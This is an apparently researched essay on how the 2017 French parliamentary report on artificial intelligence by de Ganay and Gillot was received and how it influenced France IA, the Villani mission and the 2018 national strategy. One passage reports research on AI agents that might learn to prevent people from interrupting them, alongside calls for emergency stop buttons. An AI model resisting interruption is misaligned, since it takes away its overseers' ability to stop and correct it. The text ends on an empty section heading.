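# Reception and influence of the 2017 de Ganay–Gillot report on France's AI policy

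## The 2017 report and the French AI initiatives around it

*Pour une intelligence artificielle maîtrisée, utile et démystifiée* ("For a controlled, useful and demystified artificial intelligence") is a report by the deputy Claude de Ganay and the senator Dominique Gillot. The French parliament's science and technology office adopted it on 14 March 2017. De Ganay and Gillot wanted more public research and light legal constraints on it, and they thought much of the public's fear of AI was unfounded.

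In the same months as the de Ganay–Gillot report, the government launched an AI plan called France IA, and the CNIL, France's data protection authority, ran a public debate on the ethics of algorithms. In March 2018 President Emmanuel Macron announced a national AI strategy with new public money and a set of research institutes, which look much like what de Ganay and Gillot had proposed a year before. It is hard to tell whether the similarity comes from their report, because several French bodies were making similar proposals at the time.

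### The Office and its two rapporteurs

The Office parlementaire d'évaluation des choix scientifiques et technologiques (OPECST, or the Office) is made up of deputies from the National Assembly and senators. A law of 8 July 1983 created it to inform Parliament about the consequences of scientific and technological choices (OPECST, 2023). For each subject, the Office appoints rapporteurs from among its members. They investigate and write a report, and the Office votes on it.

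Adoption does not change the law or oblige any minister to act. The Office also cannot open an inquiry unless someone else in Parliament refers the subject to it. De Ganay and Gillot asked in their conclusion for further work on AI in 2017 and 2018, and for the Office to press the government to take up their proposals, but they could not ensure that either would happen.

De Ganay and Gillot came from opposing parties. He was a deputy for the Loiret and a member of Les Républicains, the main party of the right. She was a Socialist senator for the Val-d'Oise and chaired the national council for scientific, technical and industrial culture, which advises on the public's relation to science. They wrote as parliamentarians and relied on the researchers they interviewed for technical knowledge.

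The Senate's economic affairs committee referred the subject of AI to the Office (OPECST) on 29 February 2016, about two weeks before AlphaGo, a program from Google's British subsidiary DeepMind, finished beating the Go champion Lee Sedol. The Office named the two rapporteurs on 18 May and considered their feasibility study on 28 June, according to OPECST's *Compte rendu n° 78* (2016). The study found that the Office had already examined robots, digital health and big data in farming, but never AI as a whole.

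The rapporteurs had little more than six months before parliamentary work was due to stop for the elections at the end of February 2017, so they narrowed the report's scope and described it as exploratory. They focused on research, ethics, law and education, and treated economic and industrial questions as secondary. They left medicine largely for later work. They also excluded defence, partly because they expected military secrecy to block them.

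De Ganay and Gillot began their hearings and visits in September 2016. They travelled to Switzerland, Britain, the United States and Brussels, attended a seminar on AI ethics at Arcachon, and held a day of public hearings at the Senate on 19 January 2017. They met Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, and Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, both of whom took the long-term dangers of AI seriously. The Office adopted the report unanimously.

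### Three words and fifteen proposals

In *Toward a Controlled, Useful and Demystified Artificial Intelligence*, the official English summary of April 2017, de Ganay and Gillot explained the three adjectives in the title. They wrote that AI should be controlled, meaning as safe, transparent and fair as possible, and useful, meaning that it respects humanist values and benefits the public at large. It also needs to be demystified because, in their view, it struggles to win social acceptance largely due to unfounded alarmist visions.

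Most of the report's argument concerned the need to demystify AI. The rapporteurs believed that France had excellent AI researchers and a lively set of start-ups, but underestimated both and risked falling behind. They thought fear of the technology could make this worse by encouraging lawmakers to restrict research, and that a calm debate therefore required a public that knew what the technology was. They still took some worries seriously, and wrote at some length about biased data, opaque algorithms, personal data and the filter bubbles of social networks.

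Their fifteen proposals fall into three groups, one for each word. Five come under "controlled".

Proposal 1 is to avoid overly heavy legal constraints on AI research and to make any rules European or even international rather than national. De Ganay and Gillot argued that strict rules would raise the costs of compliance and of bringing products to market, and they refused to stretch the precautionary principle to limit research in advance. They wrote that the law would have to adapt to new risks after an informed public debate, but they saw no urgency in 2017 because the technology was changing so quickly. The proposal's intended scope is a little unclear, since its wording covers research while the costs they cited fall mostly on products.

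Proposal 2 calls for safe, transparent and fair algorithms and robots, and for a charter. For safety, the rapporteurs wanted an emergency stop, the "red button", and logs that would let investigators trace a malfunction to the decisions behind it. They admitted that an abrupt stop can also do harm. Transparency was even harder to achieve, because nobody had a satisfactory theory of why deep learning, which trains many-layered artificial neural networks, worked so well. They recommended choosing a transparent method when it performed equally well.

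The charter would be international if possible and European otherwise. It would codify good practice, limit the imitation of living beings, and always let people know whether they were dealing with a machine or a human. It would not grant robots legal personality. The rapporteurs doubted that anyone could fully meet these standards but kept them as goals.

Proposal 4 is to create a national institute or commission for the ethics of AI and robotics. It would lead public debate on the principles that should govern the technology, coordinate research on explaining algorithms, and make proposals to the authorities. Its members would include researchers, social scientists, associations and NGOs, and private companies could help fund it. SYMOP, a trade association for makers of production machinery, had already proposed an ethics committee for robotics, and two researchers, Max Dauchet and Laurence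 Devillers, had raised the idea of one for AI in conversation with the rapporteurs. A government that later created such a body would therefore not necessarily have taken the idea from the report.

The other two proposals in the group concern ethics teaching in specialised degree courses (no. 3) and retraining for workers whose jobs AI changes (no. 5).

Proposal no. 6, one of six under "useful", is to restore the place of basic research and strengthen public research relative to private research, while encouraging the two to cooperate. The rapporteurs thought that only basic research could solve the problems of opaque algorithms and biased data. They wanted projects that ran longer than the usual three to five years and did not split the field into narrow specialities, and they suggested large labelled datasets on the French language, the job market and anonymised health records. They did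 no costing of their own, but cited an estimate of about 100 million euros a year for ten years, in public and private money, by Bertrand Braunschweig, who directed a centre of the computing research institute Inria.

In proposal 9, the rapporteurs asked for more AI courses in higher education and for at least one international, interdisciplinary centre of excellence in AI and robotics. Two or three centres could be created, building on existing strengths such as Inria, the LAAS laboratory in Toulouse and the École normale supérieure, and they would not need a single physical site. If creating a centre proved impossible, the rapporteurs would settle for better coordination among France's existing institutes. Quite different policies could therefore count as meeting the request.

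The rest of the group covers European industrial champions (no. 7), investment in socially useful applications (no. 8), prize competitions for researchers (no. 10), and the place of women and minorities in the field (no. 11).

The four proposals under "demystified" all concern public understanding:

- **No. 12:** computing lessons in primary and secondary schools, with a place for AI and robotics.
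- **No. 13:** information campaigns, an international AI and robotics fair in France, and educational television.
- **No. 14:** public education about the practical consequences of AI and robots, so that workers can look ahead to the changes with some confidence.
- **No. 15:** vigilance about spectacular and alarmist uses of the idea of AI.

No. 15 is less drastic than it sounds. To carry it out, de Ganay and Gillot had in mind checks on advertising, a non-binding professional charter and work with journalism schools, and they insisted on freedom of expression.

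### What the rapporteurs wrote about superintelligence

De Ganay and Gillot dated the public argument over AI to January 2015, when 700 researchers and entrepreneurs signed an open letter on its potential dangers. The letter came from the Future of Life Institute, an American organisation that works on large-scale risks from technology, and more than 5,000 people had signed it within a year. In the French summary, de Ganay and Gillot wrote that no serious argument ("aucun argument sérieux") supported this warning, but that it had still strengthened irrational fears. The English version is slightly harsher, with the phrase "no scientific basis or serious argument". It also gives the letter's title, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, which suggests a research agenda more than a simple warning.

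De Ganay and Gillot did not count superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that far exceeds human abilities in nearly every field, among the risks of the short or medium term. They did not say in either summary how many years the medium term covers, so this claim is hard to test. They called the imminence of superintelligence, which "several media figures" had prophesied, "just a fantasy". They wrote that it was uncertain whether the threat was real in the long run.

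De Ganay and Gillot were more careful in the body of the report. They wrote that it made no sense to deny the possibility of strong AI, meaning machine intelligence comparable to a human's and not confined to set tasks. They thought it just as unreasonable to announce that it was imminent or to give a date, because nobody could demonstrate such a thing scientifically. This is hard to reconcile with "fantasy", because if nobody can demonstrate a date, nobody can rule out an early one. The rapporteurs even quoted Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, who warned that strong AI might arrive sooner than expected.

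They noted that AlphaGo might be the best Go player in history but could not talk or tell a cat from a dog. This was a fair reason to doubt in 2017 that superintelligence was close, but weak evidence about whether it would arrive in later decades.

The rapporteurs also relied on John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment about a person who knows no Chinese but answers Chinese questions correctly by following a rulebook. Searle concluded that a program can simulate understanding without having any. His argument concerns what goes on inside a machine, so even if he is right, a system that understood nothing could still outperform people or harm them. The rapporteurs' best evidence was perhaps the testimony of working researchers such as Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, who thought many people who wrote disaster scenarios did not know the limits of the field.

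The rapporteurs still did not dismiss the risk of losing control over AI systems, and they called for more research on it. They cited Google's work on agents that might learn to prevent people from interrupting them. They also described a French study of a military crisis in which individually harmless AI components become dangerous in combination, without the machine intending harm. LeCun had asked how to align the values of truly intelligent machines with human moral values. He thought this problem was some decades away, and the rapporteurs thought the question was already worth asking.

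When he presented the report on 14 March, de Ganay wondered whether the big American technology companies and Elon Musk focused on human extinction to avoid talking about privacy and the use of data, but the rapporteurs gave them the benefit of the doubt.

### France IA, the CNIL debate and the order of events

Thierry Mandon and Axelle Lemaire, the junior ministers for research and for digital affairs, launched France IA on 20 January 2017, one day after the Office's public hearings. Seven working groups of researchers and companies were to define the country's direction in AI. The government presented the resulting plan on 21 March, a week after the Office's vote. Its main measures were:

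- a strategic committee to carry out the working groups' recommendations
- a French-led bid for a European flagship research project, worth an estimated one billion euros
- a programme to attract and keep AI researchers, and shared research infrastructure
- a public-private consortium to identify or create an interdisciplinary AI centre
- investments of more than 25 million euros each in ten French start-ups within five years
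- AI strategies for five sectors, among them health, finance and the car industry, and platforms for sharing data
- a consultation on AI and employment

The interdisciplinary centre closely resembles proposal 9. The Office had voted only a week earlier, too late to explain the resemblance, and the working groups had started in January, so it is more likely that the idea was already in circulation. The published report describes the France IA plan, which can mislead readers about the order of events. De Ganay had told the Office on 14 March that the rapporteurs would add the government's announcements once they were made.

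The rapporteurs regretted that France IA came too late to be included in the ten-year national research strategies, and they worried that its funding might follow narrow specialities. They still asked for the plan to continue.

The CNIL's debate on algorithms arose from the Digital Republic law of 7 October 2016, which gave the authority the task of reflecting on the ethical and social questions that digital technology raises. The CNIL responded with a series of public events. De Ganay and Gillot knew of the debate and designed their ethics institute to go beyond it, so their report cannot have caused the debate.

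The 2017 elections then replaced the president and the government behind France IA. The new prime minister, Édouard Philippe, asked Cédric Villani, a mathematician and newly elected deputy, to lead an inquiry on AI. Gérard Longuet, by then president of OPECST, spoke of Villani's inquiry and the 2017 report together at one of the office's meetings, so the report was still known in Parliament.

| Date | Event |
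|---|---|
| 7 October 2016 | The Digital Republic law gives the CNIL its task on digital ethics |
| 19 January 2017 | The Office holds public hearings on AI at the Senate |
| 20 January 2017 | The government launches France IA |
| 14 March 2017 | The Office adopts the report |
| 21 March 2017 | The government presents the France IA plan |
| April to June 2017 | Voters elect Emmanuel Macron president, then a new National Assembly |
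| During 2017 | The CNIL runs its debate on algorithms, with a synthesis due in the autumn |
| September 2017 | The prime minister gives the AI mission to Villani |
| March 2018 | Villani reports, and on 29 March Macron announces the national strategy, AI for Humanity, with 1.5 billion euros of public money |

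## How parliament, the press and researchers received the report

The Office adopted the report unanimously, but several members had reservations. The minutes, which de Ganay and Gillot printed at the end of their report, show that five other members spoke before the vote. They argued mostly about a robot tax, Europe and women in science. None questioned what the rapporteurs said about superintelligence.

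### The debate of 14 March 2017

The sharpest disagreement was over whether to levy social security contributions on autonomous machines that replaced human workers. Gillot suggested this in her own name while presenting proposal 5, on retraining. She had taken the idea from Mady Delvaux, a Luxembourg member of the European Parliament who had written a report on robotics. De Ganay opposed any special tax on AI or robots because he thought it would discourage research and business, and because VAT and corporation tax already applied. He called this the rapporteurs' only disagreement and said even that word was too strong.

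Bruno Sido, the Office's first vice-president, accepted every proposal except the fifth. He said the Office did not deal with social or tax policy and should leave them to Parliament's standing committees. Jean-Yves Le Déaut, its president, asked what distinguished a robot from any other machine, and wanted the subject moved from the proposals to the body of the report. Senator Catherine Procaccia thought it belonged in a wider review of how France pays for social protection.

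Gillot replied that she was offering a subject for reflection, not a proposal. Procaccia then brought up Benoît Hamon, the Socialist candidate for president, who wanted a robot tax. Gillot said her candidate's tax was not a good solution because it would send a negative signal to AI research, but she did not explain why her own levy would send a better signal.

Senator Fabienne Keller and Le Déaut both thought the proposals were too focused on France. Keller pointed to the number of AI researchers in China and wanted every proposal to apply at least to Europe. Le Déaut cited the Oviedo Convention, a treaty on biology and medicine whose Article 13 forbids heritable changes to the human genome, and asked whether it was time for a similar agreement on AI, perhaps supervised by UNESCO.

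De Ganay answered that proposals 1, 2 and 7 were already European in scope. Gillot agreed that Europe was the right level, but said that the European Commission staff they had met in Brussels knew less about AI than the rapporteurs did. According to de Ganay, these officials had not heard of the White House and House of Commons reports on AI. The complaint may have been fair, but it did not address Le Déaut's question about a treaty and a world body. The closest the report comes to either is the charter in proposal 2.

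Proposal 11, on women and minorities in AI research, drew opposite reactions. Sido said he knew of no sexism or hostility to diversity in science, and that the Americans recruited the best people from all over the world. Keller said women made up only 24% of researchers in robotics and positive discrimination would probably help. De Ganay wanted more women in the field but admitted he did not know how to achieve this.

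Senator Delphine Bataille asked how France compared with other countries in public investment and computing power, whether its legal constraints were excessive, and whether any country offered a model of organisation. These were perhaps the meeting's most useful questions for anyone turning the report into policy, but the minutes record no direct answer.

Le Déaut also wanted the conclusion to state that every robot and AI-based machine must remain under human control. Gillot said that the "red button" in proposal 2 already covered this, but agreed to repeat it. The Office then voted for the report, subject to the drafting corrections members had raised. The published conclusion omits the sentence and makes a weaker commitment, saying that people can and must identify, anticipate and control the risks of AI. Proposal 2 still includes the emergency stop, so the omission changed little in substance,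 and it may have been an oversight.

Gillot criticised fears of AI more harshly in the meeting than in print. She told her colleagues that AI had trouble gaining social acceptance largely because of mistaken catastrophist visions "propagées par des ignorants" (spread by ignorant people). The published conclusion calls these visions unfounded but does not mention ignorant people. Her description would have fit the open letter of January 2015 poorly, since its signatories included Stuart Russell, whom the rapporteurs had met.

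The other members may have agreed with her or thought the matter too remote to discuss. Either way, their unanimous vote is weak evidence that they had weighed the argument about superintelligence.

### Why a follow-up was unlikely

When the rapporteurs asked for further work on AI, Le Déaut reminded them that they would first have to win re-election and wait for a new referral. Both rapporteurs' seats were up for renewal that year. De Ganay kept his, but by December Gillot had left the Senate and Gérard Longuet had replaced Le Déaut as president of the Office.

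The rapporteurs had also lost a contact in government when Axelle Lemaire, the junior minister who launched France IA, left office at the end of February. She had spoken at their public hearing in January and answered their written questions. A week after the Office's vote, the government presented France IA in front of President François Hollande, so ministers had their own plan to defend and only a few weeks left to defend it.

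Most readers could not see the report at once because the rapporteurs were still adding the government's plan to it. Olivier Ezratty, a consultant who writes about technology, dated its publication to mid-April in a postscript to *Les hauts et les bas du plan France Intelligence Artificielle* (2017), on his blog Opinions Libres. The first round of the presidential election was on 23 April, so it was a bad time to interest politicians in a long report on research policy.

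The Office returned to AI before the end of the year. The agenda in OPECST's *Compte rendu n° 8* (2017) shows that on 7 December it heard an interim report from Cédric Villani, by then its first vice-president, on the mission the government had given him. The rapporteurs thus got something like the continued attention they had asked for, but it went to another person's inquiry. OPECST's minutes record that Longuet mentioned the 2017 report at a meeting on Villani's final report in April 2018. This is weak evidence of interest, since a president introducing a speaker would probably mention his own institution's earlier work anyway. It is also weak evidence of what the more than 900 deputies and senators thought of the report, since most of them had no part in the Office's work.

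### The press and one early review

Articles about the report in the national newspapers of March and April 2017 are hard to trace, though there may have been some. If coverage was thin, the timing would explain it fairly well. In March, journalists interested in French AI policy could write about a plan whose launch the president attended, and by the time the parliamentary report came out, they had an election to cover.

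Journalists were interested in the robot tax, one of the report's subjects, before the report came out. Gillot told the Office that the public radio station France Inter had given an entire programme to the tax, and she linked the debate to Delvaux's proposals.

De Ganay had told the Office that most media coverage of AI ethics was sensationalist or even alarmist, and that most articles in French newspapers and magazines did nothing to correct the distorted picture the public got from films. He gave the meeting no figures for this. Concern about such coverage was one of the reasons for proposal 15, on alarmist uses of the idea of AI.

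Ezratty's postscript is short, but it does assess the report. He thought that the opening chapters explained the main concepts of AI very well, and the number of specialists whom the rapporteurs had met impressed him. He also had several criticisms:

- **Vague wording.** Ezratty wondered what "favoriser" (to favour or encourage) could mean in proposal 2, which is to "favour" safe, transparent and fair algorithms. The rapporteurs did name some means, such as the emergency stop and logs of a machine's decisions. But they did not say who would have to install them or what would happen to a company that refused, so the criticism seems right.
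- **Overlap with France IA.** He noted that both documents recommended teaching AI from primary school. The rapporteurs said only that they wanted to go a little further than what schools already offered. The overlap also shows how hard it would be to trace a later school reform to either text.
- **Length.** The report ran to 500 pages and the France IA documents to 350, which he called a fine barrier to entry. This is a little unfair, since the Office had also published a short summary, and Ezratty linked to it.

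He also wrote that after the opening chapters the rapporteurs concentrated on regulation, such as the law of robots. Several long chapters do, but most of the fifteen proposals concern research, teaching and public information. He did not mention superintelligence or the 2015 letter.

Ezratty was much harder on France IA, to which he devoted the rest of the article. He complained that its actions had no one in charge, no budget and no timetable, and that a plan from a government at the end of its term had little chance of taking effect. He did not criticize the parliamentary report on these grounds, although it also had no budget or timetable.

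### Researchers and associations

De Ganay told the Office that the scientific community had been looking forward to the report. At the same meeting, he criticised the Association française pour l'intelligence artificielle (AfIA), a learned society founded in 1993, so AfIA had the most reason of any group to respond. He said it had about 300 members, seemed rather closed in on itself and ought to look beyond its own limits. He contrasted it with the Paris Machine Learning meetup, an informal group with 5,205 members. The comparison is not quite fair to AfIA, since signing up for a meetup takes much less commitment than joining a learned society.

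AfIA's *Bulletin No 96* (April 2017) contains a partial answer to the criticism, although it comes from a talk given before the criticism was made. AfIA's president, Yves Demazeau, said in January at a morning conference held with the MEDEF, the main French employers' federation, that the association had 359 members the previous year and was growing. He also described a national conference, an annual forum for industry and a free monthly newsletter that anyone could receive, which suggests that the association was not closed to outsiders.

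But Demazeau also said that AfIA had far too few members from industry. He thought French AI research was at a disadvantage because it had split into about ten themes with almost as many associations. He and de Ganay agreed that the field was fragmented, and Demazeau had been working on the problem since 2011.

The bulletin's editorial opens with the government's AI strategy, and its table of contents lists nothing on the parliamentary report. The April issue may have been too early to cover it. Researchers may also have found little in the report to argue with. At the January conference, Thierry Mandon, the junior minister for research, had complained that American multinationals were plundering French laboratories of their best people, and the president of the MEDEF had said much the same. De Ganay used the same verb, "piller", in March. Many likely readers of the report had already heard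 its diagnosis, and some had contributed to it. Demazeau had testified at the hearing of 19 January, and members of the Paris meetup had answered a consultation for the rapporteurs.

The Association française contre l'intelligence artificielle (AFCIA) disagreed with the rapporteurs about nearly everything. It considered research towards superhuman AI illegitimate and dangerous and wanted a worldwide legal ban on AI research. De Ganay and Gillot heard the association's president, the engineer Cédric Sauviat, and his colleague Marie David in November 2016. The account of their hearing takes up about eleven pages of the annexes, more than that of almost any other private hearing.

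Before the Office, though, de Ganay treated the association mainly as a sign of a certain climate of anxiety in France, which he said was apparently the only country to have such an association. He also said that the rapporteurs had been very surprised when the writer Jacques Attali called for a moratorium on AI in late 2016. Neither remark addresses AFCIA's argument, which the rapporteurs answered by saying that AI is above all beneficial and that nobody can show scientifically when strong AI will arrive. This is a reasonable case against a ban on all AI research, but a weaker one against a narrower ban on attempts to build superhuman systems, because people can be unsure when a danger will arrive and still want to avoid it.

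The rapporteurs also heard people who were more enthusiastic about radical change. Laurent Alexandre, a surgeon and entrepreneur who writes about AI and transhumanism, testified twice. So did Alain Bensoussan, a lawyer who headed a robot rights association. The rapporteurs rejected legal personality for robots, and Gillot told the Office that transhumanism, the movement to improve human nature through technology, resembled a religion and amounted to a denial of human nature. These witnesses all spoke before the Office adopted the report, so their testimony does not show how it was received.

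The passage dismissing the Future of Life Institute's 2015 letter seems the most likely to have drawn objections, but public objections from French AI researchers in 2017 or 2018 are as hard to trace as the newspaper coverage. Critics could have pointed to an inconsistency in the rapporteurs' own statements. On 14 March, after Gillot had dismissed the letter, de Ganay described the Asilomar principles, 23 rules for AI that came out of a January 2017 conference of the institute, as a reference guide for the ethics of the field. The rapporteurs had visited the institute, but they did not explain why they respected the principles and not the letter.

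Renaissance Numérique (2022), a French think tank on digital policy, cited the report in a footnote to the introduction of a survey on AI. It observed that the debate had left out ordinary citizens, so it questioned internet users. The think tank might have used the survey to test the rapporteurs' belief that unfounded fears were holding AI back, but the footnote gives only the report's title, rapporteurs and date. The citation shows that the think tank knew of the report, but not whether it agreed with the argument.

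The Panthéon-Sorbonne university timeline *Chronologie des principales actions des autorités publiques françaises sur l’intelligence artificielle* places the report's adoption in December 2017, nine months late. The compilers may have copied the date from the next entry, the CNIL's report on algorithms, which did come out that month. They summarised the Office's report accurately and repeated, without comment, its claim that the imminence of superintelligence was a fantasy. But a reader who trusted their date would conclude that the Office had reported three months after Villani began his mission, too late for him to have used the report at the start.

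## What Villani's mission and the 2018 strategy took from the report

Villani began his mission on 8 September 2017, six months after the Office had adopted the report, so his team could use it from the start. The prime minister wanted a strategy that would make France and Europe more competitive in AI and bring the benefits to the whole of society.

Villani and the official who later coordinated the strategy both discussed the report at meetings of the Office, in December 2017, April 2018 and September 2019. At least one of the two rapporteurs attended each meeting. Villani was also the Office's first vice-president, and at the first of these meetings he said he wanted the Office to gain influence. Both speakers therefore had reasons to praise the report, so their remarks about particular proposals are better evidence of its influence than their general compliments.

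### The mission at its halfway point

On 7 December 2017 Villani told the Office that his mission relied on earlier work. He said that France IA, though written very quickly, had done an excellent job of mapping the field, and that the de Ganay–Gillot report had been very useful "pour le calage et l'instruction" of his own report (roughly, for setting its direction and preparing its contents).

Gillot had already attended one of Villani's hearings, and his team planned to question her formally so that they could compare results and make full use of the Office's work. Because a hearing takes time, the plan suggests real interest in the report. But the minutes that OPECST published also show that the team had already taken evidence from about 250 people, so Gillot was only one of many sources.

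Villani linked two of his likely recommendations to the report. The first concerned European law. He thought the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's new law on personal data, would make citizens trust the technology more, but he did not want Europe to add heavier rules. He said de Ganay and Gillot had already recommended this. Their position matches his less closely than he suggested, since their proposal 1 is about legal constraints on AI research and he was talking mainly about data. But all three preferred European rules and wanted to keep them light.

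The second was about who should handle the ethics of AI. Villani considered extending the remit of the national bioethics committee, using the CNIL or the national digital council, or creating an independent body. He thought the CNIL and the digital council would have conflicts of interest on some subjects. He leaned towards the independent body and noted that de Ganay and Gillot had preferred it too.

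He also hoped to sharpen the diagnosis, go deeper into questions that others had already identified, and propose concrete actions, because he thought the main difficulty was getting from the present situation to the desired one. To show how quickly the diagnosis was becoming outdated, he recalled that the rapporteurs had written of "potential" Chinese giants. Nine months later, he said, these companies were already giants. Gillot replied that she and de Ganay had known the companies were growing fast and had wondered when they would become dominant.

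Gillot said she was very touched that Villani's work continued hers and de Ganay's. She added that their report had come out at the same time as France IA's but that they had started first. Her dates are correct, but they do not show that France IA borrowed anything from the report.

Gillot, who by then chaired the national advisory council on disability, mainly asked for disabled people to have a visible place in the national strategy. Villani agreed that work on disability often produces tools that everyone can use, and he had already listed disability among the fields for experiment. But he did not make it one of his four priority sectors, which were health, transport, the environment and defence, and none of the five sector chapters in his final report is about it.

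### The Villani report and its sources

In the foreword to *Donner un sens à l'intelligence artificielle* ("Giving meaning to artificial intelligence"), Villani (2018) thanked the "excellentes sources" that had helped his team get started. He named France IA's report first, then the Office's 2017 report, then the CNIL's work on algorithms and that of an advisory council on employment. This is the firmest evidence that his team used the 2017 report, because he was writing for a much wider readership than the Office. He did not say there which ideas came from which source.

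France IA was more directly connected to the mission. Villani had sat on its orientation committee and introduced the main session when the government presented the plan on 21 March 2017, according to France IA's *La stratégie IA en France* (2017), the press kit for the event. Gillot spoke on a panel there the same afternoon. Three of the six people on Villani's team, Charly Berthet, Anne-Charlotte Cornut and François Levin, had been rapporteurs for the France IA working group led by Hindi, Janin and colleagues (2017), which produced *Anticiper les impacts économiques et sociaux de l'intelligence artificielle*. None of the six came from the Office's staff. The team's experience is therefore usually enough to explain the recommendations that Villani shared with France IA.

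On 5 April 2018, a week after publication, Villani presented his report to the Office and the National Assembly's economic affairs committee. OPECST's *Compte rendu n° 14* (2018) records his explanation of the phrase "Donner un sens" in the title, which can mean to give a direction, to make sense of something, or to explain it. He said that de Ganay and Gillot had already insisted on the need to explain AI, and that his team did so again because the subject should not remain confined to experts.

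The credit was fair, as four of their fifteen proposals were about public understanding. But later in the same meeting, the deputy Marie-Noëlle Battistel attributed much the same message to the France IA report that Axelle Lemaire had started. Villani could have taken the idea from either report or from neither, since most people who promote a new technology want the public to understand it better.

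Villani also agreed with the rapporteurs about superintelligence, though he did not credit them. He said the singularity, a hypothetical point at which AI escapes human control, was not a danger then and would not be for a long time. He worried more about economic practices that increase inequality, and about political manipulation of the kind that Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy that targeted voters, seemed to have carried out.

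Villani claimed that every expert working on these subjects in Europe shared his view of the singularity, and like the rapporteurs, he cited Yann LeCun. The claim was wrong, since the rapporteurs had also quoted a warning from Stuart Armstrong at Oxford. He may have been speaking loosely, but someone who had absorbed that part of the 2017 report would have known about the disagreement.

De Ganay told the meeting that Villani had been able to build on the Office's work. He then suggested that the Office set up a mission to follow the strategy and its funding, and Villani agreed.

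### The money and the institutes

President Macron had announced the strategy, AI for Humanity, on 29 March 2018. Eighteen months later its national coordinator, Bertrand Pailhès, came to the Office to report on progress. The government planned to spend 1.5 billion euros of public money between 2018 and 2022, and OPECST's *Compte rendu n° 53* (2019) gives his breakdown:

- about 700 million euros for research
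- about 400 million for the armed forces
- about 290 million for the economy, including the "Grands défis", a set of innovation challenges
- most of the rest for the modernisation of public services, including health

Over a quarter of the money went to defence, which de Ganay and Gillot had excluded from their report. The government also prioritised health, with about 80 million euros for a national health data platform. De Ganay and Gillot had left most of medicine for later, but had suggested a large dataset of anonymised health records. However, Pailhès said that several reports had recommended the platform.

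The main research measure was the creation of the four 3IA institutes, in Grenoble, Nice, Paris and Toulouse. Together they had 120 to 130 research chairs, each worth 250,000 to one million euros. Pailhès admitted that this was well below the 5 to 20 million that the biggest names in the field could get in the United States or Canada. An international jury of about a dozen researchers assessed the projects and turned down Saclay, which Villani described as one of the best centres in France.

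Pailhès said that the Office was behind the first thinking on the subject in 2017, and that this had helped France position itself quickly on the international stage. When he later gave the chronology, he put France IA first and the Office second. He also told de Ganay that all the preparatory work of 2017 had sped up the strategy, even though it led to no decisions at the time. He said it had helped researchers work out whether they needed institutes, whether these should be built around chairs, and how much computing power they required.

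This is perhaps the most convincing account of what the report achieved, because the effect is plausible and does not depend on anyone copying a proposal. But Pailhès was talking about several pieces of work together. France IA probably did more of this preparation, because its working groups included many more researchers than the two rapporteurs could interview.

He also said that the Office's report had mentioned the approach used in the Grands défis, which concentrated innovation money on problems that matter to society, starting with medical diagnosis and the certification of AI systems. The approach resembles the report's proposal 8, on socially useful research, but he did not say that the government had taken the idea from the report.

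At the same meeting, Catherine Procaccia recalled that when the rapporteurs took up AI, she and several other members of the Office had thought the subject too theoretical and futuristic. By 2019, the government had a budget and a coordinator for AI.

In these minutes, Villani praised de Ganay's report, mentioned his own mission, and then said that "ce rapport" (this report) had recommended coordination between ministries. He almost certainly meant his own report, though a reader could easily think he meant de Ganay's. Villani's report has a section on appointing an interministerial coordinator, while none of the fifteen proposals in the de Ganay–Gillot report asks for one.

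### Six proposals compared

The table compares six of de Ganay and Gillot's proposals with what followed. The last row covers the coordinator. "Nothing" in the second column does not prove that nobody in France IA had the idea, because its working groups made about fifty proposals and the government published only the first actions in its press kit.

| 2017 report | France IA | Villani report | Government, by September 2019 |
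|---|---|---|---|
| No. 1: no heavy legal constraints on AI research; European or international rules | Nothing among the first actions | "Sandboxes" where companies can experiment under lighter rules | Support for the GDPR as a source of public trust |
| No. 4: a national ethics institute | Nothing new; the CNIL to finish its debate | A dedicated ethics committee | A pilot committee in preparation |
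| No. 6: more basic and public research | A programme to attract and keep researchers; shared infrastructure | Better careers, more computing power, less paperwork | About 700 million euros, research chairs, a supercomputer |
| No. 9: more AI courses and at least one interdisciplinary centre | A consortium to identify or create an interdisciplinary centre | A network of four to six institutes; three times as many people trained | Four 3IA institutes; a target of twice as many students |
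| No. 11: diversity and women in AI research | Nothing among the first actions | 40% women among students in digital subjects | No measure in Pailhès's account |
| No. 12: computing and AI in schools | AI teaching from primary school | More mathematics and computing | A compulsory digital course in the first year of the lycée, then an optional speciality |
| No coordinator | A strategic committee | A coordinator between ministries | Pailhès in the post |

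There is only weak evidence that the report influenced the 3IA institutes, although they look like its greatest success. France IA's working groups wanted a similar centre and had handed in their recommendations on the day the Office voted. The rapporteurs had also thought of three centres at most, whereas Villani wanted a national network, with members chosen through a call for projects. The rapporteurs had named a Toulouse laboratory as a possible base, and Toulouse won an institute, but a jury looking for strong research teams would have noticed the laboratory anyway.

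Research funding is also hard to attribute to the report, because France IA's *Rapport de synthèse*, the summary of its working groups' findings, begins with research and skills too. To show deputies how large the new budget was, Villani compared it with France IA's figure of 1.5 billion euros over ten years. The government had promised the same sum over five.

The strategy provided about 140 million euros a year in public money for research alone, more than the 100 million that Bertrand Braunschweig had estimated and the rapporteurs had cited. Braunschweig also helped present France IA's report to President Hollande, and by 2019 he was working on the national research programme at Inria, which coordinated it. The government could therefore have learned his views without reading the 2017 report.

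The strategy also partly departed from proposal 6, in which the rapporteurs sought to strengthen public research relative to private research. The government welcomed new laboratories from DeepMind, Samsung and Fujitsu, and a later law allowed public researchers to work part-time for companies. Pailhès said that the government would rather have researchers leave for a company in Paris than for one in California. He conceded that in March 2018 the government might have seemed to be undermining the public research it relied on, but he insisted that supporting that research was the main aim. The rapporteurs had also asked for more cooperation with companies, so they might have accepted the compromise.

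Villani's proposals on women went further than the rapporteurs'. He set a numerical target and proposed mentoring and targeted publicity to reach it. But his target covers students in all digital subjects, while the rapporteurs' proposal 11 is about AI researchers. These measures may be an example of the concrete action he had promised in December, but there is no sign that he based them on their proposal.

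The new school courses came from a general reform of the lycée. Pailhès pointed out that a partly independent council sets the curriculum and that he had no authority over it. He thought teachers might introduce some AI in the final year.

The evidence of influence on Villani is strongest for proposals 1 and 4, because he mentioned both positions and linked them to the rapporteurs. He may still have reached his own view first and then noticed that they agreed. On ethics, he had also heard from people who could make the case independently of the report. Max Dauchet, one of the two researchers who had discussed an AI ethics committee with the rapporteurs, was at the meeting of December 2017. The other, Laurence Devillers, had helped to present France IA's findings that March.

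## The CNIL debate and French AI governance since 2018

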